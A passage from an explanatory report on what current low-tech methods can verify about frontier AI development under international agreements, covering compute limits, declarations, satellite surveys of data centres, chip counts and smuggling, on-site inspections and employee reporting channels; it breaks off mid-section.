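# What Can Be Verified Today About Frontier AI Development: Simple and Precise Claims Under Low-Tech Checks

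## What it means to verify a claim about AI development

Verification means checking that the parties to a rule or an agreement keep to it. In AI, the rules concern how companies and governments build and run the most capable models, including how much computing power may go into a model, which tests it must pass before release, and whether a particular data centre may operate. The usual precedent is nuclear arms control. Under several treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) each reported the number, type and location of its own weapons. Each side then checked the other's report with satellites and on-site inspections. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the inspections mostly involved simple measurement. AI offers less to measure, because an inspector can count missiles but can see almost nothing of a calculation by standing beside the computer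 running it.

The effort to bring such checks to AI companies goes back to April 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed ways for developers to move from statements of principle to claims that outsiders could test. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The think tank IFP counted more than 1,300 employee signatures and pointed out that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies. Someone therefore has to turn the goal into concrete, checkable claims before any checking can start. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines this step for the two countries.

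### Chips, clusters and compute

AI chips are processors specialised for the huge number of multiplications and additions that AI models require. A cluster is a linked group of these chips under one operator, and a data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, counts chips scattered over many locations as a single cluster if one entity controls them all. Finding no chips in one building therefore proves little about what its owner can do elsewhere.

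Developers use these chips mainly for two jobs, training and inference. Training makes or changes a model by adjusting the billions of numbers (the "weights") that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers. Most chips that can do inference can also do training, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains, so the presence of the chips does not show which job they are used for. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international agreement to halt or limit AI development.

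Compute is the amount of calculation used or available. People count it in chip-hours or in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). Baker and colleagues assume that Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, one H100 would need roughly 580,000 days to perform 10^26 operations, a number this report will use again as an example of a legal limit. Ten thousand H100s would need 58 days. Real runs never reach the peak, and if the chips averaged 40 per cent of it (an assumed figure), the run would take nearly five months.

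A run of that size easily counts as "large-scale" in the RAND paper, which uses the term for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for multiple months. Baker and colleagues limit themselves to such work because overseeing small jobs would mean intruding on ordinary computers and would require much finer instruments. They concede that this leaves a gap, since a dangerous model, once trained, may not need thousands of chips to do harm.

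### Prover, verifier and declaration

The prover is the party that makes a claim about its own conduct, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Both terms come from computer security. A prover may be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The verifier may be a government body or a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects many states, while Washington and Moscow inspected each other.

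*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on fitting checking equipment to existing data centres, assumes the worst of both sides. Its prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules undetected. Its verifier is a rival government working with its own companies to steal the prover's weights, code and training data under cover of inspection. A check that revealed everything would fully satisfy such a verifier, but no prover would agree to it.

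A declaration is a prover's report of its chips and how it uses them. In the RAND scheme, organisations declare which large clusters they own and what they do with them. The list of clusters is much less sensitive than the declaration of use. It gives a competitor little to copy, and the Cold War powers told each other where their nuclear bases were. A full declaration of use would contain the model weights and training code, which are most of what an AI company has to sell. Baker and colleagues would therefore have provers submit it through technology that lets the verifier run agreed tests without seeing the contents.

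Declarations already exist in law in a weaker form. The EU, the US and China have rules or initiatives under which developers must document what their systems can do. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), such self-reporting does not replace external verification, but it does give the verifier a definite claim to test. For example, an inspector who finds 20,000 chips can tell that 5,000 are undeclared only if the developer has declared 15,000.

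### Precision and deception

People often call a claim "hard to verify" without separating two quite different difficulties. One is precision, or how fine a distinction the check has to draw. The other is deception, or how much money and skill the prover may put into defeating the check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* treats them as separate axes, "robustness" and "precision", along which the technology has to climb. (Amodo is an engineering firm that builds prototypes of verification equipment, so it has a stake in the climb.)

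This report organizes the evidence by whether a claim is simple or precise. A simple claim concerns a coarse, observable fact and allows a wide tolerance. A precise claim concerns content, an exact quantity, or the complete absence of something. The field has no standard line between the two, and many claims fall somewhere in the middle.

How likely a prover is to deceive a verifier depends on who the prover is and what it stands to gain. MIRI notes that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law, so a national regulator may find some of the tools needed for a treaty excessive. A verifier can have good grounds to believe a precise claim from a company that opens its records and fears prosecution, but almost none to believe the same claim from a hostile government. Confidence in a claim is robust only if it would hold against a well-resourced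 state trying to deceive the verifier.

Four claims, placed on both scales, show how far apart the difficulties can lie.

| Claim | Precision | Cooperative company | State determined to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| This site is off | Simple: a large site at work and one at rest differ grossly | A visit should settle it | Hard to fake under continuous access; easier to move the work to another site |
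| This site does no training | Precise: a complete absence, on chips that could do it | Records and staff can support it | Training can pass as inference, or run in small doses |
| This model used under 10^26 operations | Precise near the limit, simpler far below it | Training records can support it | Part of the run can go unreported or take place elsewhere |
| This model saw only this data | Precise: content and a complete absence | Records can support it, if they are complete | A very small undeclared addition is enough |

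The difference between the top two rows has a direct political consequence. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The parties would also give up inference, including services nobody objected to, because they can check that a data centre is off but can't yet check that a running one isn't training. Better tools would let the data centres restart.

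A cap on training requires more verification than a ban. Under an "inference only" rule, any training is a violation, but if some training is allowed, the verifier has to measure it and distinguish the permitted amount from the excess. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls this arguably more technically demanding, but warns against focusing most of the field's efforts on the inference-only rule.

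A rough check can verify a numerical claim when the true figure is far enough from the limit. A site with 1,000 H100s could perform at most about 5 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, a twentieth of the 10^26 limit, so counting the chips is enough to show that the site stayed under the limit that month. The count does not establish how any particular model was trained, because its developer might have trained it elsewhere and copied it in.

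The claim about data has no comparable slack. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule covering 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because a prover could break the stricter rule with a small amount of compute. If a training run spreads 10^26 operations evenly over its data, training on a forbidden thousandth of that data takes 10^23 operations, which 580 H100s could finish in a day. Checks that rely on random samples and approximate measurements may be unable to distinguish a violation of that size from noise.

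Even a perfectly measured total would not be enough to verify compliance with more detailed rules. The working draft on low-trust verification makes this objection to relying on coarse figures, such as the number of operations used in training or the share of a cluster's time spent on inference. For example, if a rule allows only approved models to run, a verifier could know exactly how much inference took place and still not know which model ran.

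### The four sub-goals

How does a verifier get from single facts about chips and sites to the conclusion that a prover has obeyed a rule? Baker and colleagues took a framework from the IAEA and reworked it for AI. They split the task into four sub-goals, each of them a claim to check:

1. The prover really carried out the uses of compute that it declared.
2. Those declared uses comply with the rule.
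3. The clusters the verifier knows about have no large undeclared uses.
4. The prover has no large hidden clusters.

If all four claims are true, then every large use of compute complied with the rule, because the claims leave no place where a non-compliant use could have happened. This argument is deductive, so the uncertainty comes from the evidence for each claim. The paper suggests that a verifier might settle for, say, 90 per cent credence.

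Suppose every large model must pass a test of whether it would help someone make biological weapons before it can be widely released. A company that wants to release a model that would fail has four ways to evade the rule, each of which defeats one sub-goal and leaves the evidence for the other three intact. It can declare a different, harmless model and claim that its servers are running that one. It can declare the real model truthfully and hope that nobody notices the missing test result. It can declare that a known cluster was partly idle and run the model on the supposedly idle chips. Or it can run the model on a cluster the verifier doesn't know about.

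The second route, in which the prover is honest but non-compliant, is easy to overlook. A verifier can confirm every line of a declaration and still miss a violation that the prover reported openly. A violation could also fall between the categories if a prover commits half of it on a known cluster and half on a hidden one, with each half too small to count as large-scale. Baker and colleagues would deal with this by setting the threshold for each check below the rule's threshold, for instance at half of it.

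Showing that a model complied with a rule, such as a limit on operations or on a test score, does not show that the rule keeps anyone safe. The RAND paper leaves that question to others.

### Claims that need fewer checks

The full set of sub-goals supports very broad statements, such as "none of this country's large-scale AI activity breaks the rule". Many useful rules are narrower, and Baker and colleagues work out in an appendix which sub-goals are unnecessary for verifying them.

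A rule that limits how much computing power someone may own requires the least verification. The verifier takes the declaration of clusters and looks for hidden ones. It doesn't need to check what the chips are doing.

Positive rules, which require a prover to do something, also need just one sub-goal, but a different one. For example, if a rule requires a company to serve customers with the model it advertises and not a cheaper substitute, the verifier has to confirm that the declared inference took place as declared. The company's use of its other chips, including any undisclosed ones, doesn't affect whether it followed this rule.

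Verifying that a prover never did something is harder than verifying that it did. If the prover claims to have done a run, it can show the verifier the records and let the verifier repeat part of it. It has no equivalent evidence for something it never did, so the verifier has to account for everything the prover could have done instead, including during the idle hours of known clusters and on any clusters the verifier doesn't know about. Overlooking even one cluster matters because activity there could make the negative claim false, whereas it wouldn't affect a positive claim.

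Even so, if a negative rule covers only model development, the verifier does not have to confirm the details of every service provided to customers. It can be enough to establish how much compute went to development and how much to everything else, and then to examine the development part closely. The same holds in reverse for a rule that covers only deployment. This only works if the verifier can sort the two kinds of work reliably, and a cheat would try to make that sorting fail.

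By this standard, "this site is off" is also a negative claim. It is easy to verify only because it covers a single site and concerns only whether that site is running at all. Verifying that "every large site in this country is off" would again require a search for hidden clusters. Claims about operations and data require such a search even in their simplest form, because they concern a model, which can have been worked on anywhere.

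### The weakest link

Baker and colleagues rate a verification regime by its weakest sub-goal, because a prover needs only one way to cheat. Suppose a verifier would catch 90 per cent of false declarations, 90 per cent of declared uses that break the rule, 80 per cent of undeclared uses on known clusters and 30 per cent of hidden clusters. A prover free to choose among these will build a hidden cluster and face a 30 per cent chance of detection, not the 72.5 per cent average of the four figures. Raising the detection rate for hidden clusters to 60 per cent would double that prover's risk, while raising the first two rates to 99 per cent would not change it.

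Adding a second, independent check on a weak point helps more than improving the check on a strong one. If the first check would catch 30 per cent of hidden clusters and the second would catch half, the two together would catch 65 per cent (they miss 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent). Independence is a strong assumption, and if a prover can defeat both checks with the same trick, the second adds little.

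The weakest-link rule is an acknowledged approximation. It assumes that all routes require about the same resources from the prover, but building a secret cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial project and takes far more than falsifying a log entry. The rule also doesn't account for a prover who spreads small violations over several routes.

Whether a 30 per cent chance of detection is enough depends on the penalty. The working draft on low-trust verification borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, meaning one who will cheat but badly wants not to be caught. Cheating is no longer worthwhile for this adversary once the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. The penalty must therefore be more than about 3.3 times the gain if the chance of detection is 30 per cent, and about 1.1 times if it is 90 per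 cent. Repeated checks can also help. If each yearly round had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding the hidden cluster, five rounds would have an 83 per cent chance of finding it. But later rounds add nothing if the verifier missed the cluster in the first year because of a blind spot that persists.

Detection rates also leave out false alarms. If five provers in a hundred cheat, and a check catches 90 per cent of cheats but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest provers, then checking a hundred provers will raise 14 alarms on average, between nine and ten of them false. An accusation based on an alarm alone would be wrong about two times in three. The working draft says that a treaty soon collapses if every technical fault counts as a breach, and that deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off anomalies as faults. It proposes that the parties agree in advance on a procedure for investigating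 an anomaly in successively greater depth until they can attribute it to error or to malice.

### Low-tech measures

Low-tech measures are checks that use tools already in ordinary use: site visits, satellite images, seals, cameras, records and interviews. The term describes the tools, not how precise the claim is or how hard the prover may try to deceive. For example, a hostile state may be able to break a high-tech security feature inside a chip but may find it difficult to get around a low-tech measure such as a guard at a gate.

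Low-tech measures are attractive because they require no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the longer study behind MIRI's summary, finds that physical inspections to locate AI chips could start immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres. Getting that access is a diplomatic problem rather than an engineering one. A government that would tolerate satellite surveillance may not let foreign inspectors count chips and install cameras, so MIRI expects inspections to need a tighter and more detailed agreement than remote methods would.

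Some people think this kind of access could be nearly sufficient for verification. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that a deal with China need not wait for futuristic technology, and propose that both governments give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Their proposal works best for known companies and clusters, where auditors can count the chips and question the staff. It does not give auditors access to buildings that the prover has not declared.

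## Finding, counting and inspecting data centres

Auditors can only inspect data centres they know about, so they start by finding them. Satellite images and power connections help them list candidate sites, and records from chip makers and sellers give the total number of chips those sites should hold between them. Auditors then visit each site to establish what it holds, and return later to check for changes. Most of the precision comes from the steps that need the prover's cooperation.

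### Finding sites from outside

A modern AI data centre looks different from a warehouse when seen from above. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, runs a public survey of data centres. According to the survey's *Methodology*, analysts look for a combination of three features. The first is rectangular cooling units with fans, which stand around the building or on its roof because the chips produce so much heat. The second is a row of backup generators, usually diesel, alongside the building. The third is a nearby substation that connects the site to the grid. In China the substation is often inside its own building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

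The search for data centres usually begins with a written source, because nobody can scan the whole globe at high resolution. For example, Epoch's analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

To estimate a site's size, the analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans. They use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit removes. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the total cooling capacity indicates how much power the computing equipment draws. Dividing that by the power needed per chip gives an estimate of the number of chips.

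Epoch's analysts estimate that their power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. A site they put at 100 megawatts (MW) would usually draw between 71 and 140 MW. They partly tuned their model on the same reference values they use to judge it, so its estimates for new sites may be less accurate. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. The model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

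Estimating computing capacity from power adds another error, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 MW of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100.) An H100 needs 700 watts, or about 1.2 kilowatts with Epoch's general allowance for the surrounding equipment. The same 170 MW would therefore run about 140,000 H100s, so an analyst who wrongly assumed the site used H100s would overstate its capacity by about 70 per cent. Even with that error, the analyst could tell that Horinger is far smaller than the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at just 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

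The survey started with 13 of the largest American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and had grown to 86 sites by September 2026. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably not deliberately hidden, since the survey leans towards the United States, large sites and sites that opened in 2024 or later. Epoch warns that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute.

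Governments should do better, because they have better satellites and their own intelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is MIRI's draft of a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development.

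All of this requires very little access from the prover. Satellite images are sold commercially, and free, low-resolution ones are taken often enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Permits are the most useful other source. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and capacity. Epoch had six sources for the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas. They put each building at between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Analysts can't use permits as a cross-check where local authorities don't publish them, and those places may matter most for a treaty between rivals. Both governments would also need to agree on how to interpret the satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not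 explain in detail how to do this.

Outside surveys can support claims about where a large site is and roughly how big it is. They provide much less evidence about whose work it does, because cloud companies rent their chips to AI developers. Epoch often cannot find out who uses a site or how much of it they use.

### Counting the chips that ought to exist

To check whether a list of sites is complete, a verifier needs an independent figure for how many chips exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because several data centres can increasingly train a model together, and partly because few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors inside them, and only the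 Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors.

Public data alone gives a useful but rough count of chips sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data starts with Nvidia's reported revenue from AI computing, splits it between types of chip and divides by estimated prices. For sales up to October 2025, this gave 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed round figures of 4 million and 3 million, excluding China, so the Blackwell estimate was about 15 per cent too low.

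The two estimates add up to within about 2 per cent of Huang's total. That is partly luck, because one error offset the other, and Epoch had also adjusted some of its Hopper prices in light of the disclosure. Most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Bookkeeping errors can matter too. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for April 2026 reports one that had inflated the estimated world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Chinese chips are even harder to count, since Epoch's figures for Huawei rely on outside analysts' estimates.

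Access to sellers' records would narrow the error. Scher and colleagues propose that national authorities collect several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, and that foreign inspectors check samples of them. They also propose monitoring new chips from the factory, through packaging and sale, to installation at a declared site. The nearest precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of certain factories for thirteen years, weigh the vehicles that came out and x-ray some of them. Missiles are large enough for this to work, but inspectors at a chip plant would need a way to tell AI chips from others, because they could learn little about what a chip can do from its outside.

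Suppose that with such access a verifier estimates that manufacturers have made 5 million AI chips, with an error of at most 2 per cent. The true figure then lies between 4.9 and 5.1 million. If inspectors visit every declared site and count exactly 5 million chips, up to 100,000 could still be elsewhere. If they count only 4.9 million, anywhere from zero to 200,000 could be missing, so the gap would not justify an accusation.

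Recounting the sites doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because it lies in the total number of chips. Broken and scrapped chips add to that uncertainty. Epoch doesn't account for them, and MIRI's draft would count every broken chip as working until inspectors had seen it destroyed.

The table shows how much a gap of 100,000 matters by giving the time needed to reach 10^26 operations and 10^24 operations, the latter being the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for any training run. It assumes H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

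| Hidden chips | Accuracy needed in a total of 5 million | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Finding them, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2% | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks | Easy |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.5 days | 5 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 2 weeks | 4 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5 months | 40 years | Possibly quite difficult below this size |

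An inventory with a 2 per cent error can therefore rule out only hidden stocks so large that satellites should find them anyway, at least if the chips are all in one place. It cannot support the claim that no hidden cluster exists, but it could support a weaker one, such as that no more than 100,000 chips are missing. Whether that is good enough depends on the limit on operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need four years to exceed a ceiling of 10^26 operations, but only two weeks to exceed MIRI's ceiling.

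### What a visit can confirm

Once inside, inspectors can easily recognise a data centre. They can check a random sample of servers instead of counting every chip, which would be slow at a large site. Suppose a site declares 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers of eight chips each, and 125 of the servers are fakes. If inspectors open 60 servers chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. If only 25 are fakes, they need to open about 300 for the same chance. The owner must not know in advance which servers the inspectors will open.

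The arithmetic assumes that an inspector who opens a fake will recognise it, and a recent criminal case shows why that assumption needs care. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which announced an indictment in March 2026, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent many of them on to China and replaced them with thousands of non-working replicas, first for the manufacturer's own auditors and later for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. The charges are unproven, but if they are true, a count by eye could have matched the expected number while the real servers were in another country. Switching on the sampled servers and timing them on a known calculation would expose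 replicas of this kind, but it requires more of the owner than a visual inspection.

Inspectors also need the right to look at everything. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang partly explained the gap to the US Senate in December 2026. He said that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before installation, and that at some point Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look at all the boxes.

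Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. The stock count revealed a specific discrepancy of 50,000 chips, but it did not show whether they were in boxes or in China. Nvidia had no power to insist on an answer and could only refuse to sell more.

A treaty could grant that power, and nuclear and missile treaties offer several models. Under the 1991 START treaty, Washington and Moscow carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years, though inspectors at missile factories had to stay outside the buildings. Chip inspectors would have to go inside to check the declared number, because the chips are indoors. They would need something closer to the system at American nuclear power plants, where the national regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial site.

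A count is valid only for the day inspectors make it, but seals and cameras help keep it current. A seal on a rack shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera at the door shows what has left. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. On the next visit, inspectors can concentrate on broken seals and newly installed racks, and take a smaller sample of the rest. Without seals, they would have to start the count again, and an owner could also move chips between sites so that they were counted twice. To prevent double counting, the draft treaty would have governments register each chip's serial number where it has one, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

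With this access, a verifier can check whether a company is within a cap on the number of chips it owns at its known sites, often without going inside. Suppose the cap is 100,000 H100s and the outside estimate is 50,000. Even if that estimate is too low by a factor of 1.4, the true figure is 70,000 and the company is within the cap. If the estimate is 80,000, the same error would put the true figure at 112,000, so the verifier would need to go inside and count.

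### What an inspector cannot see

Even a perfect count does not show whether the chips are training a model or running one. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a server looks the same whether it is answering a customer's question or doing a forbidden training run. Someone standing beside it can see how it is cabled and whether it is on, hear the fans and feel the heat. They cannot see the numbers, which are patterns of electrical charge inside a sealed package and change too fast to follow. A screen could display a description of the work, but the operator controls the software that produces it.

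Some signs of a data centre's work, such as changes in power draw and network traffic, can be detected from outside, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates classifying the work from these signs as difficult when a state is trying to disguise it.

With the methods of 2025, training a large model required chips to exchange far more data than inference did. If a rule allows only slow connections between groups of chips, the groups can still run models for customers but cannot efficiently train a large model together. *Mechanisms* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a very slow link to everything else. Under such a rule, inspectors, who cannot see the calculations, could partly check how the chips are used by looking at the cables. The method would weaken if developers found ways to train with less communication, which they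 are trying to do.

### Gathering chips and switching them off

Governments can also choose rules that are easier to check. Scher and colleagues would require every set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept at a declared site that foreign inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would come near the limit. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of small clusters would move them into bigger facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

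The limit of 16 H100s follows from the draft's thresholds for training. A run above 10^22 operations would need approval, and one above 10^24 would be illegal. Someone who kept that many chips at home and ran them at 50 per cent of peak speed could break the approval rule in about a week, but would need about two years to break the ban.

Consolidation makes the claim simpler because 500 chips in an unlisted building would be a violation just by being there. Without the rule, inspectors who found them would have to work out what the chips had been computing, which they can't do by looking. The rule would also lead honest owners to move their clusters to the declared sites, so an unexplained building with heavy cooling would stand out more.

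Finding every cluster would take time. The main text of the draft gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Its appendix has a slower schedule, in which authorities would monitor all clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years to cover the rest. According to the draft, the limit of 16 would be hard to enforce, and it was chosen partly because a lower one would be even harder. The draft also cites a precedent for setting rules according to what inspectors can detect. The nuclear test ban of 1963 did not cover underground tests, because each side would have struggled to detect the other's.

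Military and intelligence data centres are a further difficulty. The draft would allow less physical access to sensitive sites and more automated monitoring. That may be the only way to get armies to agree, but it gives inspectors the least access to the places where a government could most easily run a secret project. The draft also raises the concern that treating sites differently might look unfair.

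Under the draft, the owner must switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off. Inspectors then only have to check whether the chips are drawing power, rather than what they are computing. A large data centre in operation gives off as much energy in heat as a small town uses in electricity, and Epoch's analysts already use thermal images from drones to help judge when a site has started operating. Inspectors on site can also seal the power supply to the racks.

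A data centre that has shut down may still draw some power, and a verifier has to allow for it. Suppose a site built for 100 MW of computing equipment may keep drawing 1 MW for lighting, pumps and security after it shuts down. If the owner secretly used all of that for computing, it could run about 800 H100s. These would need five years to perform 10^26 operations, so the leftover power hardly matters if that is the limit, but they would pass a limit of 10^24 in 18 days. A verifier who relies on distant readings of heat or power therefore needs a generous limit on operations, while one who can seal the racks does not.

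### Smuggled, dispersed and underground chips

Chip smuggling into China gives some idea of how many chips can go unrecorded. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had nevertheless brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

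The analysts used two methods to reach their estimate. They added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. They also estimated sales by dealers in China's grey market. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. Their closeness is reassuring, although some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

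Epoch's estimate is weakest on the share of smuggling that is detected. Its central guess was 25 per cent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allowed anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Earlier estimates of smuggling have similarly wide ranges. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. A gap in trade statistics may also point to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

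Nobody now seriously disputes that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang telling senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled." He said the chips go astray among "our customers' customers' customer".

Smuggled chips still count towards the world total, because they came out of a factory, but the records no longer show where they are. An American estimate of China's stock based on legal sales and domestic production would have missed about a third of it. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so Beijing could find many of them and include them in a declaration. The worry is that it might choose to leave them out, because foreign sales records are less likely to reveal that omission than the omission of other chips.

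The best argument for outside surveys is that chips need power to be useful. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 120 MW for its computing equipment, whether or not it appears on any list. Such a cluster also requires a substation or a power plant, heavy cooling, and a staff of builders and technicians, some of whom may talk. The argument is strong for a single large site but gets weaker as the chips are spread across more sites. If the same chips were split evenly among twenty sites, each site would hold 5,000 H100s and need only about 6 MW, far below the size at which Epoch's coverage becomes patchy.

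Dispersal also has drawbacks for the cheat. The sites must exchange data to train a single model, which is slower over long distances, and each extra site is another that a verifier might find. If a verifier had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each of the twenty sites, it would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. That chance is lower if the sites are hidden in the same way.

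Building a data centre underground hides little besides the building, because power still has to come in from outside. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could bury the transmission lines, but argue that the digging would take a long time and be visible to satellites. They think it unlikely that any large data centre has buried lines today. A harder case is a cluster that shares the power supply of a legitimate facility. Aluminium smelters use comparable amounts of electricity, and the draft suggests that inspectors might visit all of them to check that none has become a data centre.

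A data centre must also release its heat, but it need not look like a data centre to do so. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips without obvious external fans, and Amazon was not trying to hide them. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips grow hotter. Its error figures come from sites whose owners had little reason to conceal them, and which had often been named in the news or a permit before anyone looked at a satellite image. A government with years to prepare a secret site would leave fewer such leads, so Epoch's record is weak evidence about how often a search would find such a site.

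## Employees, interviews and intelligence services

A government can hide a data centre from satellites, but it still needs people to build and run it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways for a verifier to learn from these people. Employees can report a violation through a protected channel or accidentally reveal one in an interview. Without the prover's consent, a foreign intelligence service can also recruit them or intercept their messages.

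None of this requires much new technology. A reporting programme needs a secure room, trained staff and a credible promise of protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates reporting programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Five include protection for whistleblowers, four include interviews or human sources, and only two would track where AI researchers work.

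### Who would know

Each kind of violation needs different accomplices. The table condenses the RAND paper's lists and leaves out the officials who order a violation, since they would always know about it.

| Violation | Staff who would have evidence of it |
|---|---|
| False or non-compliant declaration, such as a swapped model or an invented test result | Researchers and engineers on the declared project; specialists who tamper with the checks |
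| Undeclared work on a known cluster | Researchers and engineers on the secret work, or on permitted work altered to cover for it; the cluster's managers |
| Hidden cluster | All kinds of technical staff; builders, maintenance workers and guards; suppliers of chips and power; finance, purchasing and legal staff |

The hidden cluster has the longest list, which is fortunate because it is the violation that chip counts and satellite images are least able to rule out.

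A frontier AI project can involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Companies define "contributor" differently. The lists probably omit most builders and suppliers, but many of the people on them would know only their own part of the work.

Employees can also expose attempts to defeat technical checks. One interviewee with chip manufacturing experience told the RAND team that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several layers of approval. Someone trying to break a chip's security would probably also need specialists, who are few. One academic put the number of hardware security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, and another counted at least 200 in Europe. A verifier might be able to offer most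 of the leading researchers a chance to report such attempts.

### Reporting channels and interviews

A secure website is not enough to protect an employee from a hostile state. Tools such as Tor hide internet traffic, but they don't help someone who works under a camera or on a computer that the state has broken into. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier secure a small office near the prover's. The prover would regularly send all the relevant employees there for visits of equal length, so that a visit would not single anyone out.

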